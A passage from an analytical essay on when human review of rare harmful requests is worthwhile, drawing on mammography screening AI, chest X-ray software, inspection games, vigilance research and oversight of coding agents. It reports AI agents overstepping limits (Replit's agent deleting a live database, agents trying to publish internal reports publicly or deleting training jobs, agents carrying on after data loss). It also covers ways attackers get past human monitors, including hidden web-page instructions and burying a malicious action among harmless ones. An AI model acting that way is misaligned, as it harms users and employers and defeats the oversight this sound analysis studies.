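Sorting can still be worthwhile because most of the cancers are in the top pile. Suppose radiologists detect 75% of cancers in an unsorted stream. After sorting, they detect 85% in the top pile but only 50% in the rest. If the top pile contains 85% of the cancers, overall detection rises to 0.85 × 85% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 80%, even though it falls by a third among women with lower scores.

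MASAI's designers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Lång and colleagues expected the radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk.

The danger is that the software and the radiologist overlook the same cancers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 87% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening scored 10 on the version used in MASAI, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had one reader instead of two. Many of them may not have been visible to a second reader either.

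### What caused the improvement?

Second readings cannot explain why the software group did better, because every mammogram in the control group had a second reader, compared with about 7% in the software group. The improvement must have come from something else, such as the marks on the images, the radiologists' knowledge of the scores or the instruction to recall women with the very highest scores.

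MASAI cannot separate these causes because the radiologists worked with all of them at once. Separating them would require a trial with more groups. In one, software might sort the mammograms without showing radiologists the scores or marks. In another, radiologists might see the marks on unsorted mammograms.

The Korean study AI-STREAM suggests that the software's advice can help even without MASAI's sorting of mammograms into single and double reading. In a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's help and 5.01 without it, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The number of recalls did not change significantly.

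There is also evidence that prevalence alone changes how radiologists judge mammograms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who had cancer. Radiologists read them without knowing this proportion, and read them again at least six weeks later with advice from software. The table compares their decisions with those made at the original screening, using sensitivity (*d*′) and criterion (*c*), as in the baggage experiments.

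| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Half with cancer, no software | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Half with cancer, with software | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

When cancer was common, the radiologists needed much less evidence to recall a woman. They caught more cancers but raised far more false alarms. They were also worse than the original radiologists at telling cancers from healthy tissue, probably in part because the original radiologists could see the women's earlier mammograms and reported symptoms. The two groups were made up of different people, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

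MASAI's radiologists did not raise many more false alarms, so they cannot simply have become more willing to recall everyone. But they could have become more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall the rest. They recalled 14.5% of women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. They recalled only 1.2% of women with lower scores. This difference fits the designers' theory, but we would also expect it if high-scoring mammograms look more suspicious.

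### When the software is wrong

In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, the software's advice made radiologists better at telling cancers from healthy tissue but less willing to recall women. With the advice, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught only 16 they had missed. Individual readers changed their assessment from "suspicious" to "healthy" 168 times after seeing the advice, and from "healthy" to "suspicious" only six times. About a third of the changes to "healthy" were wrong.

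One reason is that the software's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged fewer mammograms than the radiologists did. Its advice can move radiologists towards that threshold, which can be useful if the threshold suits the mammograms they are reading. But the same advice can lead them into error when the software has misread an image.

Gommers tested the effect of mistaken advice with nine Dutch radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. She deliberately included many that the software had misjudged. The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, and she calculated how often a mammogram with cancer was rated higher than one without. On mammograms the software had judged correctly, its advice raised this figure from 90% to 97%. On those it had misjudged, its advice lowered the figure from 38% to between 21% and 23%.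 The size of this drop is uncertain because the radiologists already did badly on these mammograms without advice, and only nine of them showed cancers.

The marks appeared immediately in one version of the test and only on request in another. The timing made no significant difference, perhaps because radiologists saw the software's overall rating immediately in both. MASAI's radiologists also saw the software's score before they turned on the marks, so reading the image first may have protected them less than it seems.

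In some tasks, experience helps readers resist false findings from software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and software added false findings to some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal 63% of the time without the false findings and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers rated them as normal 63% of the time in both conditions. Each group made only 30 readings per condition.

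Doctors can also follow bad advice after reaching the right answer themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees classified breast images and chose what to do next. They followed the software's risk estimate in 19.4% of the cases where their own classification was right and the estimate was wrong. The nurse in the 2013 overdose likewise suspected the dose was wrong but gave the tablets anyway.

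MASAI's radiologists used their own judgment alongside the software. They were told to recall every woman in its highest-risk category unless the software was obviously mistaken, but they recalled only 39%. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the software too much if it proves safe, and the trial, which lasted less than two years, may have been too short to reveal this.

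### Clearing scans with no human reader

Some researchers propose letting software clear the lowest-risk mammograms by itself. As a rough estimate from MASAI's early results, if nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. A screening programme might well find more than one cancer by using 100 hours of a radiologist's time on something else.

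The number of missed cancers could be higher than six, because radiologists who expected to find nothing may have overlooked others. Software that reads only the image would also miss any symptoms women report. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme would need another way to make sure women with symptoms saw a doctor.

In her 2026 thesis, Gommers wrote that she knew of no study that had removed human readers from live screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists also read every mammogram. Dutch researchers are discussing a trial in which software would clear mammograms it judged normal while radiologists outside the trial continued to read them. The radiologists' readings would determine the women's care, so the researchers could measure the software's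 mistakes without those mistakes affecting anyone's care.

There is more evidence for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The table shows the three largest studies, with rates calculated from the counts in the review.

| Country | X-rays | Abnormal | Abnormal X-rays that software cleared | Miss rate | Abnormal share of cleared X-rays |
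|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 575,549 | 45% | 290 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 749 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 1,011 | 33% | 0.10% |

In all three studies, about 99.9% of the X-rays that the software cleared were normal. A hospital manager who saw only that figure could not tell that the Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Like Axelsson's broken detector, software that cleared every X-ray in the Indian study would have been right 99.7% of the time.

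The Russian result is good enough to raise doubts. The software raised no false alarms on more than 315,000 normal X-rays, and the share of abnormal X-rays was far above the 1% to 20% the review describes as usual. One possible explanation is that the study counted X-rays as abnormal because the software had held them back. The reviewers were assessing their own work in this case.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use. That seems premature, because only two of the 11 studies tested it on X-rays as they arrived, and the reviewers considered five of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The studies also count many different abnormalities, so we can't tell from a miss rate alone how many patients would come to harm.

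### Why security is harder

Data thieves can adapt to the software that looks for them, unlike tumours or prescribing mistakes. If a company sorted its outgoing connections as MASAI sorted mammograms, a thief would try to get their connection into the low-risk pile, where a single reviewer expects to find nothing. If software cleared that pile by itself, nobody would check it. The company's estimate of how few thefts were in the pile could become wrong as soon as thieves learned how the sorting worked.

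Security teams also have far fewer known examples to learn from. The developers of MASAI's software had images of more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by laboratory tests, while Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four serious incidents.

Missed cancers and medication errors are usually discovered eventually, but a data theft may never be. If a company stopped reviewing most of its traffic and then found fewer thefts, it could not easily tell whether fewer had occurred or it had missed more of them.

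Sorting as effective as MASAI's would still leave a security reviewer with very few thefts. In MASAI, 72.3 per 1,000 women with a score of 10 were found to have cancer, about twelve times the overall rate of 6.1 per 1,000. At the company with one theft in every 100,000 requests, a twelvefold increase would mean one theft in about 8,300. If the top pile held the same share of requests as in MASAI, its reviewer would read about 360 a day and see a theft about once every 23 working days.

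## Why routine approvals are automated first

A security reviewer who sees one theft in 23 working days is an obvious candidate for replacement. Her employer pays for thousands of reviews to stop one theft, and a program could learn the job from the record of all her decisions.

Repetitive approval streams cost the most to review and supply the most examples for training a program. People approve nearly everything in them, so managers conclude that review adds little. But some of the gravest harms pass through the same streams, so the worry is that organisations will remove the human check where a miss would do the most harm. The six cases support some steps in this argument much better than others.

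### Cost and training examples

Review work grows with the number of requests, and because of AI, some requests now take far less work to produce than to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. Within months of the order, automated review covered more changes than human review. The share of changes that received a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment doubled.

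Reviewers may be glad to give up the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at one company "hated babysitting approval prompts", though the company thought letting them skip the prompts altogether was too dangerous.

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a million recorded decisions contain about ten harmful requests. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have approved eight or nine of them. A program trained on these decisions can learn what people approve, but hardly anything about what is dangerous.

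Repetition doesn't always lead to automation. Baggage screening is among the most repetitive jobs, yet a person still looks at the X-rays. Hospitals have added millions of automatic alerts, but doctors still decide what to prescribe.

### What an approval rate can show

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. The table compares two reviewers with a program that approves everything. Each reviewer refuses 3% of harmless requests because they want the work done differently.

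| | Harmful requests detected | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 95% | 96.99% | 97.00% |
| Inattentive reviewer | 5% | 97.00% | 96.99% |
| Program that approves everything | 0% | 100% | 99.99% |

Accuracy here is the share of requests decided correctly, so refusing a harmless request counts as a mistake. The program that approves everything without checking never makes that mistake, and it has the highest accuracy. A careful reviewer of mostly harmless requests and a reviewer who misses 19 out of 20 harmful ones could both have an approval rate of 97%.

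Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The agent may have improved, users may have become less attentive, or the mix of users may have changed.

An approval log also does not show how much work went into each decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology start-up who had AI agents read a change, run the tests and draft a review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve it. Approving a change again after an update that altered nothing took almost no effort, but the platform recorded only an approval in both cases.

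A clean result is informative only if the check could have found something. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) gives a formula for how informative a clean audit is. Suppose a firm is equally likely to always obey the rules or always break them. A clean audit raises the chance that the firm obeys the rules from 50% to 91% if the audit would catch 90% of violations, but only to 51% if it would catch 5%.

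A stream can look harmless because the check works. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes how Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. Avenhaus notes that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and there would be no fines. If a manager then dismissed the inspectors for catching nobody, some passengers would soon stop paying again.

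Managers may read a high approval rate as a sign that requests are harmless or that people approve them carelessly, and either reading is a reason to automate. Anthropic took its 97% approval rate as a sign of carelessness.

Sometimes review adds little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly while human review was shrinking. This is some evidence that ordinary quality did not collapse, though He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects. It is almost no evidence about rare disasters, because the study covered 196,212 changes, and if one change in 100,000 were disastrous, there would have been only about two disasters among them.

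### Grave harm in ordinary requests

Good evidence shows that serious harm can pass through routine approvals. Adeyemo (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*, said TD Bank had handled more than $400 million for launderers serving sellers of fentanyl and other drugs. Anthropic describes two agent actions that an automatic reviewer stopped. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and another queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips.

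But people hear about cases like these because something went wrong or nearly did, so the cases can't show what share of grave harm comes from routine requests. Many of the most dangerous decisions have their own procedures; a hospital, for example, doesn't approve transplants the way it clears drug alerts. The evidence shows that some routine approvals lead to grave harm, but not that organisations drop the human check where a miss would do the most harm.

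### Choosing which checks to drop

Organisations can also automate selectively. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in *Running auto mode in production* uses the automatic reviewer for all his own coding but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic rules for low-risk actions that can be undone, and human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders.

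Automating routine approvals works only if someone can tell which requests are high-risk. Sorting requests by how suspicious they look may put a disguised theft in the low-risk group. Sorting them by the worst harm they could do is safer. An upload to an outside server can't be recalled, however ordinary it looks, whereas an edit to a file under version control can usually be undone.

### When human review is worth its cost

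How bad a miss would be does not settle whether a person should do the checking. It also matters how many misses she would prevent. Write *p* for the base rate, *L* for the loss from a harmful request that gets through, and *d*ₕ and *d*ₘ for the detection rates of the human and the machine. If *c*ₕ and *c*ₘ are their costs per request, the expected total costs per request are

with a person: *c*ₕ + *p*(1 − *d*ₕ)*L*

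with a program: *c*ₘ + *p*(1 − *d*ₘ)*L*

Subtracting one from the other shows that human review is worth its extra cost when

*pL*(*d*ₕ − *d*ₘ) > *c*ₕ − *c*ₘ

If *p* is one in 100,000 and *L* is $1 million, each unchecked request carries an expected loss of $10. The table shows the value of human review per request, before subtracting its cost. The detection rates for the inattentive reviewer (13.6%) and the program (89%) come from Anthropic's study. The careful reviewer's 95% is an assumption.

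| | With no program | Instead of the program | In addition to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive reviewer | $1.36 | −$7.54 | $0.06 |
| Careful reviewer | $9.50 | $0.60 | $1.05 |

Replacing the program with the inattentive reviewer would lose $7.54 per request even if she worked for nothing. The careful reviewer would be worth 60 cents more per request than the program, which pays for 36 seconds of her time at $60 an hour.

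Using both a person and the program is better than using either alone if the person is careful and cheap enough. The $1.05 figure is based on the assumption that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the program's. Adding an inattentive person is worth so little because Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the program allowed.

These sums leave out the cost of false alarms. If each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, a check that wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless requests adds an average of about 43 cents per harmless request, while one that wrongly blocks 0.4% adds two cents.

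An organisation can also apply the rule to groups of requests instead of the whole stream. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this with photographs of the eye that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made mistakes on about 5.5% of the photographs and a program on about 4%. When the program handled the photographs it was good at and doctors spent the time saved on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. On roughly 40% of the photographs, the program made no mistakes. The researchers could measure these error rates because several doctors had graded each test photograph. A security team with four known incidents cannot estimate error rates for each kind of request.

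The human detection rate also depends on how much a person has to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person reviewing 125 AI agent actions, most of them risky. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, after which the detection rate fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%. When the reviewer checked all the actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a program sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and approved the rest.

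An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the same simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time if the program referred most routine actions to the reviewer. These results depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue, which he did not test on people. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

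Even a tireless reviewer has to decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the reviewer is less likely to find a defect with each additional minute. Further checking stops being worthwhile when the remaining chance of a defect falls below the average time needed to find one divided by the cost of missing it, measured in minutes of review. Suppose finding a disguised theft takes five minutes on average, a minute of review costs $1, and missing a theft costs $1 million. Checking is then worthwhile until the chance of a theft falls below five in a million.

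At a base rate of ten thefts per million requests, the reviewer should spend about three and a half minutes on each request, and she will still miss half the thefts. If a program has already removed 89% of the thefts, about one in a million of the requests she sees is a theft, and she should not check at all. Skipping the check can therefore be a sensible response to a low base rate, provided that people know the correct rate.

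Lijo told an AI model reviewing business briefs that errors were ten times rarer than they were. The model checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. A manager who infers from a high approval rate that requests are harmless may also check too few of them.

### Losses that are hard to estimate

Companies rarely know *L* well, but they can calculate how large it would have to be. If careful review costs an extra dollar per request and detects six percentage points more than the program, it pays when

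*L* > $1 / (0.00001 × 0.06), or about $1.7 million

Managers then only need to judge whether a typical miss would cost more or less than that. Lijo recommends reporting this kind of break-even figure because people can use it even if they disagree about how much a miss would cost.

An average loss estimated from past records can mislead when a few misses cause most of the losses. Suppose 99 thefts in 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $100 million, so the average is about $1.1 million. A company with one theft a month has a 55% chance of going five years without the large one. If it estimated *L* from those five years, it would get $100,000, about an eleventh of the true average, and could easily decide that human review was a waste.

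For some harms, such as a bomb on an aircraft, people may refuse to put any limit on *L*. The rule then favours whichever check detects more, at any price, and that may be the machine. It doesn't show how much to spend. It is often better to limit the loss itself, for example by capping payments, delaying deletions or keeping passwords out of an agent's reach. These measures help even when nobody detects the harmful request.

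Mistakes can also build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that takes a share *a* of its actions without review. Each reviewed action costs *c*, and the expected harm from an unreviewed action starts at *h* but rises as more actions go unreviewed, at a rate *β*. The cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

If mistakes do not spread (*β* = 0), the best policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing when it does not. When mistakes spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even if *h* is below *c*. In one example, *h* is a third of *c* and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, so it overstates how much an inattentive reviewer would help.

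### When attackers choose the route

So far we have assumed that the company's actions don't affect the base rate. That is reasonable for tumours but not for thieves, who can seek out companies with weak controls. Argentieri, in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, said that TD's anti-money-laundering staff joked that its weak controls made it an "easy target". Karim and Amin (2025), in *The high price of negligence*, quote a chat in which one employee asked why "all the really awful ones" banked there and a colleague answered, "we are convenient", echoing the bank's slogan.

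Suppose the company drops its careful reviewer because she is worth 60 cents more per request than the program but costs a dollar more. Thieves learn that the program is the only check, and their share of requests rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Her advantage would then be worth $6 per request. The company used the right rule, but its decision changed the base rate it had relied on.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared configuring fraud-detection software for a fixed fraud rate with configuring it to allow for fraudsters' responses. Allowing for responses usually cost firms less, because assuming a fixed rate often made the software too strict or too lenient. But this approach requires estimates of what each kind of fraudster stands to gain and lose, which are hard to get. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game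 Theory* replies that ordinary decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings.

### How much detection deters

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, originally to plan arms control inspections, according to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*. In a simple version, an attacker gains *G* if nobody detects the attack, loses *F* if someone does, and gets nothing by staying honest. If *D* is the probability of detection, the attack has an expected value of

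(1 − *D*)*G* − *DF*

This is negative, and attacking is a bad bet, when

*D* > *G* / (*G* + *F*)

If a thief could sell a database for $200,000 and would regard getting caught as an $800,000 loss, a detection probability above 20% should deter him. If getting caught would cost him only $50,000, the probability has to exceed 80%. A check that detects 13.6% of attacks deters only people who stand to lose more than six times what they hope to gain.

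The formula assumes that a detected attacker loses the gain, but auditors who discover a data theft afterwards do not get the data back. If the attacker keeps *G* either way, *D* has to exceed *G*/*F* to deter him, and even certain detection is not enough when *F* is smaller than *G*. Stopping a request therefore deters more than investigating it later, even at the same detection rate.

To be deterred, attackers also have to know about the check. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), people respond to the audit rate they believe in, so a secret audit may catch offenders without discouraging them. Avenhaus likewise has the inspector credibly announce a policy.

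Such a promise is hard to keep because inspection looks wasteful when it successfully deters offences. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes what happens without a binding promise. Inspectors stop inspecting when offences are too rare to justify the cost, and offences then rise until inspection is worthwhile again. The offence rate settles where the benefit of inspecting equals its cost. In theory, a harsher penalty then leads to fewer inspections and leaves the offence rate unchanged. A company that keeps recalculating whether review is worth the cost could end up in the same position.

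*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that intrusion detection software benefits a company only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. In the paper's model, the benefit comes from deterring hackers rather than catching more of them.

None of this works on an attacker who fears no penalty. With *F* at zero, the required detection probability is *G*/*G*, or 100%. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat and colleagues, 2011) similarly concludes that ports would probably have to inspect every container to deter terrorists, unless the defender can threaten costly retaliation. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* points out that such threats may not be believable.

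An anonymous attacker who hides instructions for coding agents in web pages is in a similar position, because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. If a reviewer blocks 89% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Deterrence also can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder because it misread a request.

### The six cases compared

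| Stream | Is there an adversary? | Do misses come to light? | Can the harm be undone? | Who bears most of the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | Yes, sometimes one who fears no penalty | Rarely, unless someone uses the weapon | No, if someone uses it | Passengers |
| Medication orders | Rarely | Often | Sometimes, with quick treatment | The patient |
| Bank payments | Yes | Seldom | Rarely, once the money has moved | Victims of the underlying crimes |
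| Outbound traffic | Usually | Often late, sometimes never | No, once data has leaked | Customers and other organisations |
| Coding agents | Sometimes, through hidden instructions | Often for deleted files, less often for leaks | Often, if there are backups | The user or employer, sometimes customers |
| Mammograms | No | Often, as later cancers | Only partly, by later treatment | The woman screened |

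Automation is easiest to test where missed cases are discovered later. Turan argues that when an organisation eventually learns which decisions were wrong, as with bank fraud, it can compare people with programs and use whichever does better. The Swedish breast screening trial did roughly this, although a missed cancer can be fatal. Banks can't do the same for money laundering, because they seldom learn what they missed.

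Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Zhong and colleagues report that some agents carried on as if nothing had happened. If an agent does this after losing data, a programmer could overwrite the last good backup before discovering the loss.

Whoever decides how much to check may also bear little of the loss. If a miss costs $1 million but the company pays only 1% of it, the expected loss per request is $0.10 for the company and $10 in total. The company can follow the decision rule correctly and still check far too little. In Lijo's model, too, someone else often pays for a missed defect.

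Penalties are meant to correct this. TD's penalty was about $3 billion, or 21 cents for each of the 14.6 billion payments it did not monitor. If monitoring had flagged one payment in 400, that sum would have paid for about $80 of work on each alert. But the bank's managers did not expect a penalty that large. According to the Department of Justice, TD had paid $37.5 million in 2013 after failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in time, despite numerous alerts. The bank was the inspected party in this game, and the earlier penalty evidently didn't deter it.

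### Where the argument fails

Breast screening is the clearest counterexample, because automation strengthened the check where a miss would have cost most.

With coding agents, the argument holds only for users who were reading the prompts carefully, and few people in Anthropic's study seemed to be.

The argument also doesn't fit TD Bank, where software did not replace people who had been reading the payments. Staff could not have read all 14.6 billion of them, so even software with mediocre rules would have been an improvement. Equifax also needed a working machine more than another analyst.

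The 2013 overdose fits the argument better. The robot filled orders more accurately than people did, but it replaced staff who would probably have noticed an absurd number of tablets. A hospital that compared only the accuracy of people and robots would not have known it was giving up this check.

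## Keeping reviewers alert to rare events

An organisation that keeps a human reviewer also has to keep her alert to rare harmful requests. It can send her fewer requests, raise the share of them that are harmful, change her working conditions, or limit the damage when she misses something. Of these approaches, psychologists have studied working conditions the longest, starting with radar operators in the Second World War.

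### Mackworth's clock

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the Royal Air Force wanted to know in 1943 why its radar operators were missing German submarines, so Norman Mackworth built a test. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and had to report when it occasionally took a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour and did not recover during a two-hour session.

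A half-hour break or a telephone call reduced this decline. The caller only told people to try harder, and that instruction had no effect in Mackworth's other tests, so the interruption probably mattered more than the message.

Psychologists still disagree about why tired observers miss more rare events. They may lose sensitivity, so that rare events look more like ordinary ones, or they may adopt a stricter criterion and report only the clearest cases. Klein and Feltmate review 75 years of experiments on the question. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion changed, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the normal loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental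 conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted it would not.

Thomson and colleagues replied that such falls in sensitivity could be illusory. Suppose an observer becomes stricter, so her hit rate drops from 84% to 50% and her false alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.003%. Her true sensitivity (*d*′) is 4 throughout. With only 500 harmless items in each period, though, she would probably raise at most one false alarm in either. The researchers would see fewer hits but no clear change in false alarms, and would wrongly conclude that she had lost sensitivity. More recent experiments point to lapses, in which people stop attending altogether for a while. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case.

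The dispute matters to employers because the causes call for different remedies. Slowing the flow of items should help with lost sensitivity, and breaks should help with lapses. A stricter criterion may be learned. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supported the idea that observers begin by expecting too many targets and report fewer as they discover how rare targets are. If a screener sees many pistols in training but almost none on the job, part of the decline during a shift may be the low-prevalence effect developing. Planted items should counter that more directly than rest would.

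### Overseeing a reliable machine

Many reviewers now oversee a program that does most of the monitoring. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel tanks by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the program missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

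For some participants, the program missed the same number of faults every ten minutes, either two or seven. For the others, it alternated between two and seven. People with the alternating program were soon detecting more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among people with the steady program. When the program stopped working completely for the last 20 minutes, the people with the steady program improved but still detected fewer faults than the others.

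Among people with a steady program, whether the program missed two faults or seven made no significant difference. The groups were too small to rule out a difference, but the result casts some doubt on remedies that only make harmful items more common. People seem to have stopped checking because the program was predictable, even when it missed almost half of the faults.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. The gap between steady and alternating programs became substantial after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the program's reliability made no difference. The 1992 participants had also been told to concentrate on the other two tasks, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

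Programmers who supervise coding agents usually have something else to do. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. They then gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily noticed the defect when it made a test fail, but often missed it, while feeling highly confident, when every visible test passed. An employer will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are paying attention.

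### Manual turns and breaks

An employer can hand an automated task back to its overseers from time to time to help keep them alert. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people did two manual tasks while overseeing an automated engine display for three half-hour sessions. They detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the display for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been doing badly took over. Both groups detected significantly more failures afterwards, though the experiment lasted only about 40 minutes more.

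A bank could copy this by having analysts investigate some accounts from scratch, without seeing the software's alerts. But faults were far more common in the flight simulation than launderers are at a bank. At the rate used in 1992, someone working manually for ten minutes would have had 16 faults to correct. A reviewer approving network connections by hand for ten minutes would almost certainly see no theft, and would mostly practise approving. To make her manual turn resemble the experiment, the company would have to plant harmful connections for her to find. It would need these planted connections anyway if it gave manual turns only to reviewers who were doing badly, because it has no other quick way to identify them.

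Breaks are simpler to organise, but half an hour on and half an hour off takes two people for every post unless they have other work to do in between. Much shorter pauses may be enough. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline and took up about a tenth of the working time.

Most studies after Mackworth's tested people for between 40 minutes and two hours, so their results are a better guide to how often reviewers should change tasks than to how long a shift should be. The number of decisions may also matter, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh, and scheduling breaks would not have fixed that.

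### Fixed limits

A fixed limit blocks certain actions no matter how tired the reviewer is. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts which files the agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. The agent can work within those limits without asking for permission, which cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing.

A programmer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16. If none of the other 84 was dangerous, dangerous actions would make up about six times as large a share of the 16 that remain. If one prompt in 10,000 was dangerous before, about one in 1,600 would be now, so she would have little more reason to expect danger. The greater benefit is that actions inside the sandbox can do less damage whether or not anyone reviews them. The 84% reduction in prompts does not measure that benefit.

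Engineers can also get the limits wrong. Anthropic argues for limiting what an agent can do because any probabilistic defence will miss something, but it adds that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in these limits. Some involved network routes that the company had deliberately left open, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

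Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Each new task the agent takes on needs another setting, as Anthropic acknowledged when it introduced auto mode, and users who tire of this can loosen the limits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found limits of this kind in 16 of 21 AI agent products in April 2026. They point out that every click on "always allow" widens the limits and nothing narrows them again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after an over-broad configuration gave it write access during development work. Expiry dates on permissions would counter this drift, though users would have to answer some prompts again.

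Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way to restrict what ChatGPT's agent mode did in its remote browser. The products often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions they could not inspect or control much.

Volume caps limit the loss itself. Suppose a company lets its machines send at most 100 megabytes a day to any storage account they have not used before. A thief would need 500 days to remove a 50-gigabyte database this way, which gives other checks time to work. The cap would not stop the theft of a password, which fits in one short message. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends layering several limits, from a sandbox to restrictions on the network, the rate of requests and total spending, so that if an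 action gets past one, another may stop it. The paper presents this as a design principle and does not measure how well it works.

### Judging consequences instead of commands

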